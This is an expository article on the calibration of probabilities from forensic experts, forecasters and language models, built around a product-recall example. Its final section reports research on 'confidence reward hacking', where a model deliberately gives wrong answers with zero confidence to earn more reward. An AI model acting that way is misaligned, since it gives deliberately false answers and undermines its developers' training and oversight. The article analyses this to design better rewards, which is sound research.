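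Under the standard, an examiner who compares propositions assesses a likelihood ratio. She may also give a categorical opinion, such as that a bullet came from a particular gun, if in her judgement the observations would be impossible under any alternative. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, object that this exception allows certainty again and that data can't check it. A judgement of impossibility makes the denominator of the likelihood ratio zero and the ratio infinite. It also moves the decision from the court to the examiner.

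The statistical part of the objection can be quantified. Suppose an examiner has compared 300 pairs of bullets from different guns without a single false match. A method with a false-match rate of 1 per cent would produce such a record about 5 per cent of the time. The record therefore supports a likelihood ratio of only about 100, even if she never misses a true match. The same reasoning applies to a fact-finder that reports a probability of 1.

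Words can also overstate evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of face photographs for which most examiners chose "strong support" for the view that both showed the same person. The calculated likelihood ratio was about 27, but on the European scale that phrase is for ratios between 10,000 and 1,000,000. According to *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, the European guideline requires experts to assign a number, and to give no assessment if they can't. The British regulator also allows assessments in words.

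### Should an AI report a likelihood ratio?

A fact-finder could report a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the panel. One advantage is that the ratio can stay the same when the base rate changes. Suppose the fact-finder is calibrated for a manufacturer whose defects cause 30 per cent of reported injuries, and another manufacturer, with a rate of 5 per cent, starts using it. If injuries caused by defects produce the same evidence at both manufacturers, and so do other injuries, a stated probability of 0.4 should now be about 0.076. A probability of 0.4 leads to a recall, but 0.076 does not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.56 in both cases.

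The conversion is simple. For a calibrated fact-finder working with a base rate b,

likelihood ratio = odds of the stated probability / odds of b

The two forms of report therefore give the same information to anyone who knows the base rate. Choosing between them determines who supplies the prior, and a manufacturer with good records may have a better estimate of it than the model provides.

But an expert may still need priors to calculate a likelihood ratio, because "no defect" covers several possibilities. The crack might appear in 2 per cent of injuries caused by misuse and 32 per cent of those caused by wear. If misuse were nine times as common as wear, the crack would appear in 5 per cent of the injuries not caused by a defect, as before, and the likelihood ratio would be 12. If misuse and wear were equally common, the crack would appear in 17 per cent of those injuries and the ratio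 would fall to about 3.5. An expert who gives a single ratio has therefore made an assumption about how common each alternative is.

A language model's training text is full of information about how common things are, and it is hard to check whether the model has left that information out when asked to. Multiplying the model's likelihood ratio by the laboratory's would also count the same evidence twice if the model has read the laboratory's report.

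Researchers also disagree about whether one person can use another's likelihood ratio at all. Steven Lund and Hari Iyer argued that Bayesian decision theory covers a person's own decisions and doesn't support passing a ratio from an expert to someone else who makes the decision. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) reject this in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*.

A final probability is more useful to the recall panel than a likelihood ratio, as long as the report also gives the base rate. The threshold rule needs a probability, and a panel that has seen only the file has little reason to construct its own prior. If the panel has other evidence or a different base rate, it can calculate the likelihood ratio from the reported figures and apply it to its own prior. The likelihood ratio is much more useful to a court, which hears evidence that no single expert has seen.

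### Rain forecasts and intelligence reports

Weather forecasters have the best-known record of calibration. The US National Weather Service has given the public probabilities of rain since the 1960s. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler compared its Chicago office's forecasts with what happened and found that how often it rained closely matched the stated probabilities across the range.

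The forecasters had unusually good conditions for learning this. They can check each forecast against a rain gauge within about a day, using a fixed definition of measurable rain, and the forecast doesn't affect the weather. They also get many outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 200 events and 200 non-events for drawing a calibration curve. If it rains in 30 per cent of periods, a forecaster who makes two forecasts a day reaches both minimums in about eleven months. A manufacturer that establishes the cause of fifty injuries a year would need more than thirteen years at the same base rate.

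Intelligence analysts seldom get such feedback, and their main rule concerns language. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the US Director of National Intelligence issued in its current form in 2015, ties seven expressions to ranges of probability:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
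| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Each expression has an approved synonym, such as "remote" for the first. The directive also bars analysts from stating a likelihood and their confidence in the judgement in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two.

A shared vocabulary makes calibration testable, because someone can count how often events described as "likely" happen. The directive doesn't set a pass mark for that count. The ranges are also too wide for some decisions. "Very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 per cent, which includes the recall panel's threshold of 10 per cent, so a panel told that a defect is very unlikely would not know whether to recall the product.

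### Official standards for AI

No law or official standard appears to set a numerical calibration requirement for language models. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their providers to state the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but it gives no figure for calibration. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, doesn't give one either.

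A regulator also cannot copy a figure from the older fields. TRIPOD+AI sets no maximum calibration error, and the limit of 1 for Cllr excludes only systems that do no better than giving no information. The recall panel's limit has to be derived from its own losses. An ECE of 0.005, for example, keeps its loss from miscalibration below 0.05 per case. The panel could, however, adopt one rule from the voice-comparison consensus unchanged, which is not to use the system when nobody has tested it on cases like the one at hand.

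## Which of a language model's numbers should be judged?

A language model can supply several numbers for the same claim. Suppose the panel asks a model whether a defect caused an injury. The model may put a token probability of 0.99 on "no", write that it is 85 per cent sure of that answer, and still answer "yes" in three out of ten repeated attempts. Even if one of these numbers is calibrated, the others may not be.

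The number to judge is the one the panel will use in its threshold rule, obtained exactly as the panel will obtain it. The model's other numbers still matter because one of them may separate the cases better, and the supplier could report that one instead.

### Four sources of a probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, its output layer assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *token probability* of a whole answer is the product of these:

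p(answer | prompt) = p(first token | prompt) × p(second token | prompt, first token) × … × p(last token | prompt, all earlier tokens)

The panel could require a one-word answer and read off the probability of "yes". The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.405 and the geometric mean is about 0.74. Neither necessarily equals the probability that the answer is right. Free text also divides the probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "the hinge cracked" and "a cracked hinge". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that token probability is the only signal that doesn't have to be elicited.

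In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of wording by asking the model a second question. They showed it a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. *P(True)* is the token probability of "(A)". The proposed answer can be the model's own, though the models were worse at assessing those than answers written by people. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them improved the results.

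*Verbalized confidence* is a number that the model writes out. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) prompts the model to give only its best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)". Many later studies have copied this prompt.

The last signal is *agreement*. Someone asks the same question n times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts how many of the answers have the same meaning:

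agreement = number of samples giving the most common answer / n

For a yes-or-no claim, the share of "yes" answers serves the same purpose, though it is a rough measure when the sample is small. If the model would blame a defect in 15 per cent of attempts in the long run, there is about a 20 per cent chance that none of ten attempts will blame one. A panel with a threshold of 0.1 would then see a 0 and leave the product on sale.

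### How preference training distorts token probabilities

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by matching the true frequencies. The result is called a *base model*.

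Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, but only when the prompt listed the options with letters, so that each answer was a single token. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse, because the model chose that option too rarely. On true-or-false questions, the same model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The recall panel's threshold of 0.1 is close enough to 0 that this overconfidence may be a problem there.

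Chatbots go through preference training afterwards. In its usual form, a reward model scores responses as human raters would, and the developer adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the base model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets how closely the tuned model stays to the base model. The best solution is

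tuned probability of an answer = base probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rearrange the objective into β × ln Z minus β times the divergence of the tuned model from this solution. The first part is fixed, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero. For any two answers Z cancels, leaving

tuned odds = base odds × exp(difference in reward/β)

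Suppose the base model gives "defect" and "no defect" probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and "defect" earns 2β more reward. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11.1, which is a probability of 92 per cent. If the raters had preferred "no defect" by the same margin, its probability would have risen from 40 to 83 per cent. The evidence about the injury is the same in each case. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gives the same rule in log-odds, where training adds a constant multiple of the difference in reward. (Real training only approximates the ideal solution.)

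This can happen even when raters are unbiased. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 60 per cent of the cases that look alike to the model have a defect. The reward then averages 0.6 for "defect" and 0.4 for "no defect". If β is 0.1, the difference of 0.2 is again 2β, and the probability of "defect" again rises to 92 per cent. Always giving the more likely answer gets the most questions right, so training pushes the model towards doing that. The token probability therefore moves from how often the answer is right towards how often a good answerer would give it.

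Kadavath and colleagues saw the distortion in a preference-trained version of their own model. They largely restored calibration on three separate tests by dividing the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, by a *temperature* of 2.5. With two answers, this divides the log-odds by 2.5, which would turn 92 per cent into about 72. A temperature works well if training has stretched all the log-odds by roughly the same factor. It can't help where training has put the less likely answer on top, because an answer at 83 per cent, for example, would still be above 50 after the adjustment. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that a temperature could not undo.

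*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) traces the harm to preference training. It compares three versions of the small model Mistral 7B: the base model, a version tuned to imitate example responses, and a version that had also gone through preference training. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. The first two were both trained with proper scoring rules, so teaching a model to follow instructions is not enough to make it badly miscalibrated.

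### Asking for the number

OpenAI reported in 2023 that preference training had made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated. Tian and colleagues found the same with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They then asked several chatbots how sure they were of their answers. The table gives the ECE on trivia and school science questions.

| Model | Questions | Agreement among ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, best of four guesses |
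|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT | Science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | Science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | Trivia | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1 | Science | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |

Stated confidence often cut the error by half or more, especially when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each. On questions about common misconceptions, however, GPT-4's error was still 0.198 with four guesses. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer did not reduce the error.

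Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among sampled answers, which they used to estimate token probabilities because the companies mostly didn't release them. The study therefore doesn't directly show that stated confidence beats token probability, though people often cite it for that. For Claude 1 on trivia, stated confidence had the lower ECE. But after Tian and colleagues corrected both signals with a temperature fitted on other questions, agreement had the better Brier score (0.117, against 0.160 for stated confidence). Claude 1's stated confidence was closer to the right scale before the correction, but it contained less information about which answers were right.

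*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a more recent comparison, did use real token probabilities. GPT-5 judged which of two replies to a user was better, on 490 pairs. One method made the model answer with only "A" or "B" and read the token probabilities. The other asked the model to state the probability that A was better. Across five bins, the average error was 0.27 for the token probabilities and 0.12 for the stated ones. Where the token probability of "A" averaged 0.98, A was better in only 61 per cent of pairs.

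That average counts all five bins equally. Most of the token probabilities fell into the two outer bins, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37, so an ordinary ECE would probably have been even higher. The stated probabilities were also far from perfect. A won 46 per cent of the pairs with an average stated probability of 0.69 and 53 per cent of those with an average of 0.43, when it should have won more of the first group.

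### The text in front of the answer

The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it, though all these comparisons treat it as one number. Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much it varies in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. For each question, they fixed the model's answer, its stated confidence and the verdict on whether the answer was right. They changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability (as a geometric mean). One version used little more than the question, and another used the full prompt that had produced the answer, including the request for a probability.

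The average token probability was 0.149 in the first version and 0.732 in the second. It was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations in the first version and too high in all 20 in the second. Which signal had the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 combinations. On average, changing the text shifted the difference in ECE between the two signals by 0.287, nearly as much as the difference itself (0.304).

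Token probability also ranked the answers in a different order under the two prompts, which a change of scale alone can't cause. Its AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher number than a wrong one, rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so it ranked answers better than token probability under one prompt and worse under the other.

Kim and Kang then added the parts of the long prompt one at a time. Moving the label "Answer:" from the end of the prompt to the start of the model's reply made little difference. Most of the shift came from changing the instruction, and asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, accounted for much of it. A supplier who reports "token probabilities" without the full prompt therefore omits information that can decide the result. The method of judging answers also mattered under the bare question, where requiring an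 exact match with the reference answer changed the difference in ECE by 0.181. Under the full prompt, the same requirement changed it by only 0.005.

Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed a similar shift. But on multiple-choice questions, where the model saw the options and answered with a letter, the signal with the better AUROC never changed. The recall panel needs only a "yes" or a "no", so its case is closer to multiple choice than to free text, but it would still have to settle on a prompt before testing.

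Stated confidence can also depend on the form of an answer and on who seems to have given it. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, the models gave the usual form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form. They gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 46 per cent of such pairs the two numbers were identical. According to Kim and Kang, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that chat models are more confident in an answer of their own than in the same answer attributed to the user.

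### Scale and order

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from confusing whether a signal is on the right scale, which ECE measures, with whether it puts cases in the right order, which AUROC measures. Someone with enough past cases can usually correct the scale.

Wu and colleagues corrected the stated confidence of five models on SimpleQA with a recalibration map fitted on questions with known answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) typically fell from between 60 and 90 per cent to a few per cent. They varied the number of fitting questions for one model, and fairly few were enough for most of the improvement. Token probabilities can be corrected in a similar way. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, divided GPT-4o's logits by a temperature of 4.1, which left an ECE of 4.6 per cent on multiple-choice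 versions of the SimpleQA questions.

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) covers 23,391 solutions to mathematics problems proposed by gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. The model's average stated confidence was 0.79, but 52 per cent of the solutions were right. A fitted map that never reverses the order of two confidence numbers reduced the ECE from 0.278 to 0.008 and the Brier score from 0.302 to 0.208. It barely changed the AUROC, which measures how well the numbers rank right solutions above wrong ones (0.721 before and 0.720 after). Giving every solution the overall rate of 0.52 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.250, which is better than the raw numbers achieved but worse than the corrected ones.

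The results look less contradictory when the two questions are separated. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) adds an AUROC comparison for four chat models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, which the models answered without reasoning first.

| Comparison | Measure | Token probability or agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on trivia (Tian and colleagues) | ECE | 0.078 | 0.024 |
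| GPT-5 judging pairs (Landesberg) | Average bin error | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Five small models, full prompt (Kim and Kang) | ECE | 0.308 | 0.433 |
| Five small models, full prompt (Kim and Kang) | AUROC | 0.757 | 0.702 |
| Four chat models (Kumaran) | AUROC | 0.62–0.80 | 0.51–0.68 |

The stronger models' stated confidence tends to match their accuracy more closely than their token probabilities do, though token probabilities, read under the prompt that produced the answer, tend to be better at ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct. Stated confidence from a strong model therefore looks like the better choice for a panel that must use a raw number without adjusting it. A supplier with many past cases for fitting a recalibration map should start from whichever signal ranks the cases best, which may be the one with the worse expected calibration error (ECE). Small models' stated confidence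 is further off than their token probabilities, so testing is still necessary.

Models that reason at length before answering are another exception. Once a model has written "so the hinge must have been faulty from the start", the word "yes" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. The token probability then describes one line of reasoning:

p(answer) = sum over all lines of reasoning of p(reasoning) × p(answer | reasoning)

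Suppose a model concludes that a defect was to blame in 70 per cent of its lines of reasoning, and then gives "yes" a token probability of 0.99. In the rest, it concludes that the product was not to blame and gives "yes" 0.01. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. A panel that reads the token probability sees 0.99 or 0.01, depending on the line of reasoning. It can estimate the 0.70 by running the model repeatedly and counting how often it answers "yes". The result is only how often the model gives that answer, and preference training can distort it as before.

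*On Calibration of Modern Language Models* reports the same saturation in mathematical reasoning. Single-token probabilities were often close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated, but patterns in the probabilities over the whole line of reasoning were more reliable. In Kumaran's tests of reasoning models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the final token probability did in four of seven comparisons. The advantage of token probability in the table may well no longer hold for the models people now use for difficult questions.

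### What stated confidence follows

Kumaran mainly wanted to know whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of correctness at all. In his experiment, a model answered a question, then rated its confidence in a separate step. Later it saw its answer again and had to choose between passing it on to a fictitious user and replacing it with "I don't know". The prompt had not mentioned this choice when the model gave its rating.

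Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. With confidence given in ten labelled classes, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the choice than for correctness across the eight combinations of chat model and test. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero or negative in seven of the eight.

A model might state a genuine but noisy estimate of its correctness and withhold every answer whose confidence falls below some cut-off. Its stated confidence would then predict the choice to answer or withhold perfectly, but correctness only imperfectly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. If stated confidence were only a noisier version of the same evidence, the remainder should predict nothing. It still predicted the choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness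 (0.49, where 0.5 is chance). When he instead removed the part of token probability that stated confidence could predict, the remainder still separated right from wrong answers, with a median AUROC of 0.69.

This argument assumes that token probability captures most of the available evidence about correctness, which is reasonable for the chat models but doubtful for the reasoning models. The pattern is robust for the reasoning models, since stated confidence predicted the choice to answer or withhold better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, but the explanation is less certain. Both stated confidence and the choice still reflect the truth to some extent, because every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

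Measurements of the models' internal activity support the same conclusion. Kumaran fitted simple classifiers to the internal activity of Google's Gemma 4 just after it had answered. They predicted the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but the correctness of the answer with only 0.66. In earlier work by Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence and token probability had correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Both appeared to partly reflect a single internal state. In Gemma 3, that state contained more information about each measure than the other measure did. When the researchers pushed the state towards low confidence, Gemma 3 declined to answer 66.5 per cent of questions, compared with 7.0 per cent when they pushed it towards high confidence.

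In Gemma 3, the internal state separated right from wrong answers about as well as token probability did (an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.62), so there was little to gain from reading a probability directly from that state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy along one direction of their internal activity, while stated confidence lies along another, almost at right angles to it (a cosine below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). The two findings come from different tests, and it isn't yet clear how far either generalises. If the second holds up, a model may contain the information the panel wants but not reflect it in the number it writes.

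Kumaran's result complicates the division of labour between fact-finder and decider. Whether to stand behind an answer normally depends on both how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be. If stated confidence partly follows the model's tendency to commit, the number may already include some judgement about how serious a mistake would be before the panel applies its own. This is only a possibility, because Kumaran did not vary the consequences of errors, but it would fit the finding of Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues that mentioning payoffs changes the probabilities that small models state.

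A fitted map can still calibrate a number of this kind, whatever produced it, but the map can't add information about correctness that the number lacks.

### Too few different numbers

Stated confidence also takes very few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave only eight different confidence values when labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset). It gave exactly 95 per cent for more than half of the sentences. Another model and three other datasets showed the same pattern. In Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of exactly 100 for more than 98 per cent of its answers on one set of exam questions.

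Suppose a fact-finder gives half of all injury reports a probability of 0.05. No threshold will let the panel recall only the riskier products in that half, so it must recall all of them or none. Lowering the threshold from 0.09 to 0.06 may change nothing, if the fact-finder never gives a probability in between. Lowering it from 0.06 to 0.04 would add half the products to the recall.

Token probabilities can help distinguish cases that get the same written answer. When a model writes "95", it also gives some probability to other numbers, and Merdjanovska and colleagues use these probabilities to compute a weighted average. If the model puts a probability of 0.5 on writing 95, 0.3 on 90 and 0.2 on 80, the weighted figure is 90.5. Another case where the model wrote "95" might come out at 93. The weighted figure scored 2.3 points higher than the stated number on their measure of how accuracy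 improves as a user discards the least confident answers. The method needs no extra run of the model, but it requires access to the token probabilities, which a panel using an ordinary chatbot won't have.

### The probability of what?

It must also be clear which event a number refers to. "How confident are you?" normally asks for the probability that the model's answer is right, but the panel needs the probability that a defect caused the injury. When the model answers "no", these two probabilities add up to 1, so confusing them turns a confident "no" into a high probability that a defect caused the injury.

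Nel's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (December 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a benchmark that seems to contain this mistake. Nel gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, about events settled after the models' training data ended. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" answer, then for a number from 0 to 100 giving the confidence that the answer was "yes". It added that a model that is 70 per cent confident should be right about 70 per cent of the time, which sounds more like confidence in one's own answer.

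Two tables give inconsistent results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In one, 27.7 per cent of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9 were wrong, so about 72 per cent were right. The other gives an accuracy of 33.7 per cent for the 104 predictions between 0.9 and 1. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the corresponding figures are 85 and 31 per cent.

GPT-5.2 probably reported confidence in its own answer. Its accuracy and its score on the "yes" class imply that it answered "no" to about 230 of the 300 questions. If it had followed the instruction, it should have given a number below 50 for most of those questions, but it gave only one number that low. The second table also seems to use "accuracy" to mean the share of questions whose answer was "yes". That share was about 40 per cent, which matches the column's average over all of GPT-5.2's predictions, whereas GPT-5.2 answered 65.3 per cent of the questions correctly.

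Nel does not discuss this possibility, and only the individual responses could confirm it. If it is right, GPT-5.2 was still overconfident, but much less than it appears. In the top group, its average confidence was about 96 per cent and roughly 72 per cent of its answers were right, a gap of 24 points instead of 62. The published ECE of 0.395 is almost equal to the gap between its average number, 80 per cent, and the 40 per cent of questions whose answer was "yes". If the ECE were based on whether its own answers were correct, it would be at least 0.15, the gap between that 80 per cent and its accuracy of 65 per cent.

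The comparison between models is also less reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 gave numbers below 50 for 177 of the questions, so it seems to have understood the prompt as Nel intended, which may partly explain its much lower ECE of 0.120. Nel's conclusion that extra reasoning made calibration worse depends heavily on GPT-5.2 and is much weaker on this reading.

The recall panel could make the same mistake with a single report. If the model writes "No, 95" and the panel reads this as a 0.95 probability of a defect, it recalls a product whose stated probability of a defect was 0.05. If that probability was right, the average loss from the mistake is 0.50. The opposite mistake leads to a larger loss. If the model answers "yes" but a panel member's summary records only "5 per cent chance of being wrong", the panel could read this as a 0.05 probability of a defect and leave an almost certainly defective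 product on sale, for a loss of nearly 9.

The prompt should therefore ask for one number and spell out the claim: "the probability that a manufacturing or design defect caused this injury". A few cases with obvious answers make a cheap check. If someone tripped over a toaster that was still in its box, the number should be close to 0, and a 98 would reveal that the model is rating its own answer. (Asking for the probability of the opposite claim is another check, since the two should add up to 1.)

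The claim also has to match the outcomes in the test. "A defect caused the injury", "a defect contributed to the injury" and "investigators will blame a defect" are different claims, and for some reports one will be true and another false. If the past cases record what investigators concluded, a good ECE is evidence that the probabilities are calibrated for the third claim. A panel that wants the probability of the first must also trust the investigators' conclusions about cause.

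## Can training or correction make stated confidence accurate?

After the panel settles on a claim and a prompt, it may still find that the fact-finder's numbers don't match the outcomes. Someone can then correct the numbers after the model produces them, or train the model to produce better ones.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The three usual recalibration maps all need a set of past cases with the model's raw number and the known outcome.

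*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a single number T:

log-odds of the corrected probability = (log-odds of the raw probability) / T

A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes it away.

*Platt scaling* also allows a shift. It sets the corrected log-odds to a + b × the raw log-odds, the same line that medical researchers fit to test for weak calibration. For both methods, the analyst picks the parameter values that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

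*Isotonic regression* requires only that a higher raw number never gets a lower corrected one, and it assumes no formula for the curve. The analyst starts with the observed frequency for each raw number and merges neighbouring groups wherever the frequency falls as the number rises.

On the twenty past injuries, the best temperature is about 2.2, and the three maps give:

| Stated probability | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Observed frequency |
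|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

All three lift the ten products rated 0.05 above the panel's threshold of 0.1, so the panel would now recall them.

Temperature scaling does worst here because it can't move a probability across 0.5 or shift all of them in the same direction. If 60 per cent of the claims rated 0.5 are true, no temperature will correct this. Platt scaling can make that shift, but it misses errors that follow a curve. Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve, and in the table it copies the observed frequencies, including their noise. The 0.60 rests on five cases and has a standard error of about 0.22. Temperature scaling estimates one number from all the cases and Platt scaling estimates two, so they need far fewer outcomes than isotonic regression.

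Temperature and Platt scaling can't change a stated probability of 0 or 1, because its log-odds are infinite. This matters for models that write "100" as their confidence most of the time. The analyst has to replace those values first, for instance with 0.99, or use isotonic regression.

A correction fitted on too few outcomes can make probabilities worse. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) fitted temperatures for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The score was the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, where lower is better. On one set of comparisons between two answers, fitting on 64 pairs worsened the score on new pairs from 0.192 to 0.216. On a harder set, fitting on 32 pairs worsened it from 0.449 to 0.475. The score improved only on a test of whether answers agreed with a source text, from 0.496 to 0.304.

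Even that improvement is doubtful, because many of the labels were wrong. When a person checked the disputed items among 240 of these answers, Jev's error count fell from 30 to 10. The fitted temperature of 4.45 lowers a stated 0.95 to 0.66, and part of that reduction is probably due to the wrong labels.

### Rewarding a truthful number

Developers now train many models to reason by letting them attempt questions and rewarding the attempts. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states a confidence q, and its answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

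p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Since the reward does not depend on q, the stated confidence, a model gets the same reward for writing "99 per cent" as for stating its true confidence. A wild guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right also gets a higher reward, on average, than "I don't know".

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

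reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is therefore

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is 1.4q − q². This peaks at 0.49 when q = 0.7. Stating 0.5 or 0.9 would earn 0.45, and stating 1 would earn 0.40. In general, if the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For example, truthfully stating 0.4 for a less likely answer would earn only 0.16.

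Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several passages. They had removed some of the passages, so that many questions were hard to answer.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
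| With the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model trained only on right and wrong had a published ECE and Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would have got by writing "100 per cent" every time. The best a recalibration map could have done was replace every number with 0.63, the model's accuracy, which would have given a Brier score of 0.23. Training with the new reward lowered the Brier score to 0.21, so most of the improvement came from no longer stating 100 per cent confidence. The rest came from new information about which answers are right, which raised the AUROC to 0.69.

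Training a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right did almost as well, with an ECE of 0.07. The two approaches tied at 0.10 on mathematics, where the second model ranked the answers better. But using a second model doubles the cost, and it did slightly worse on the six other tests, with an ECE of 0.24.

The reward affected calibration much more than asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. Adding this analysis to the model rewarded only for correct answers reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

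### When a wrong answer earns more

The Brier penalty by itself would be a bad reward. For an answer with probability p of being correct, a truthful model could expect at best −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 when p is 0.7. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores higher, at 0. The +1 for correctness removes this incentive to answer wrongly, but only if it is large enough compared with the penalty.

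Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, use the term *confidence reward hacking* for a model giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting zero confidence in it, and they work out when this raises the expected reward. If the Brier penalty counts double, a real attempt with probability p of being correct has a best expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). That is negative whenever p is below one half, so on those questions the model gets a higher expected reward from the deliberate wrong answer, which scores zero.

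A logarithmic penalty has the same problem at any weight. Suppose a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). If the model truthfully states 0.01, it earns 1 − 4.61 = −3.61 if it is right and −0.01 if it is wrong. The penalty for a right answer has no limit as stated confidence approaches 0, so it eventually exceeds any fixed bonus for being right. With these weights, a deliberately wrong answer earns more on average for any p below about 0.65. A smaller weight on the logarithm lowers that threshold but never removes it, although a developer can avoid the problem by keeping the stated confidence from falling too close to 0.

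Suppose a reward is highest on average when the stated confidence equals p, the true chance of being right. As p rises, this highest expected reward changes at a rate equal to what a right answer earns minus what a wrong one earns, both at a stated confidence of p. Being right more often therefore always helps if a right answer never earns less than a wrong one with the same confidence. At a stated confidence of q, the difference is 2q for Damani and colleagues' reward, which is never negative. For the logarithmic reward it is 1 + ln(q/(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below 0.27.

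The Behavioral Alignment Score also passes, because its gap is −ln(1 − q). Its penalty for a confident wrong answer is unlimited too, so the danger comes from an unlimited penalty for *right* answers.

Tan and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions like those Damani and colleagues used, and measured its accuracy by question difficulty.

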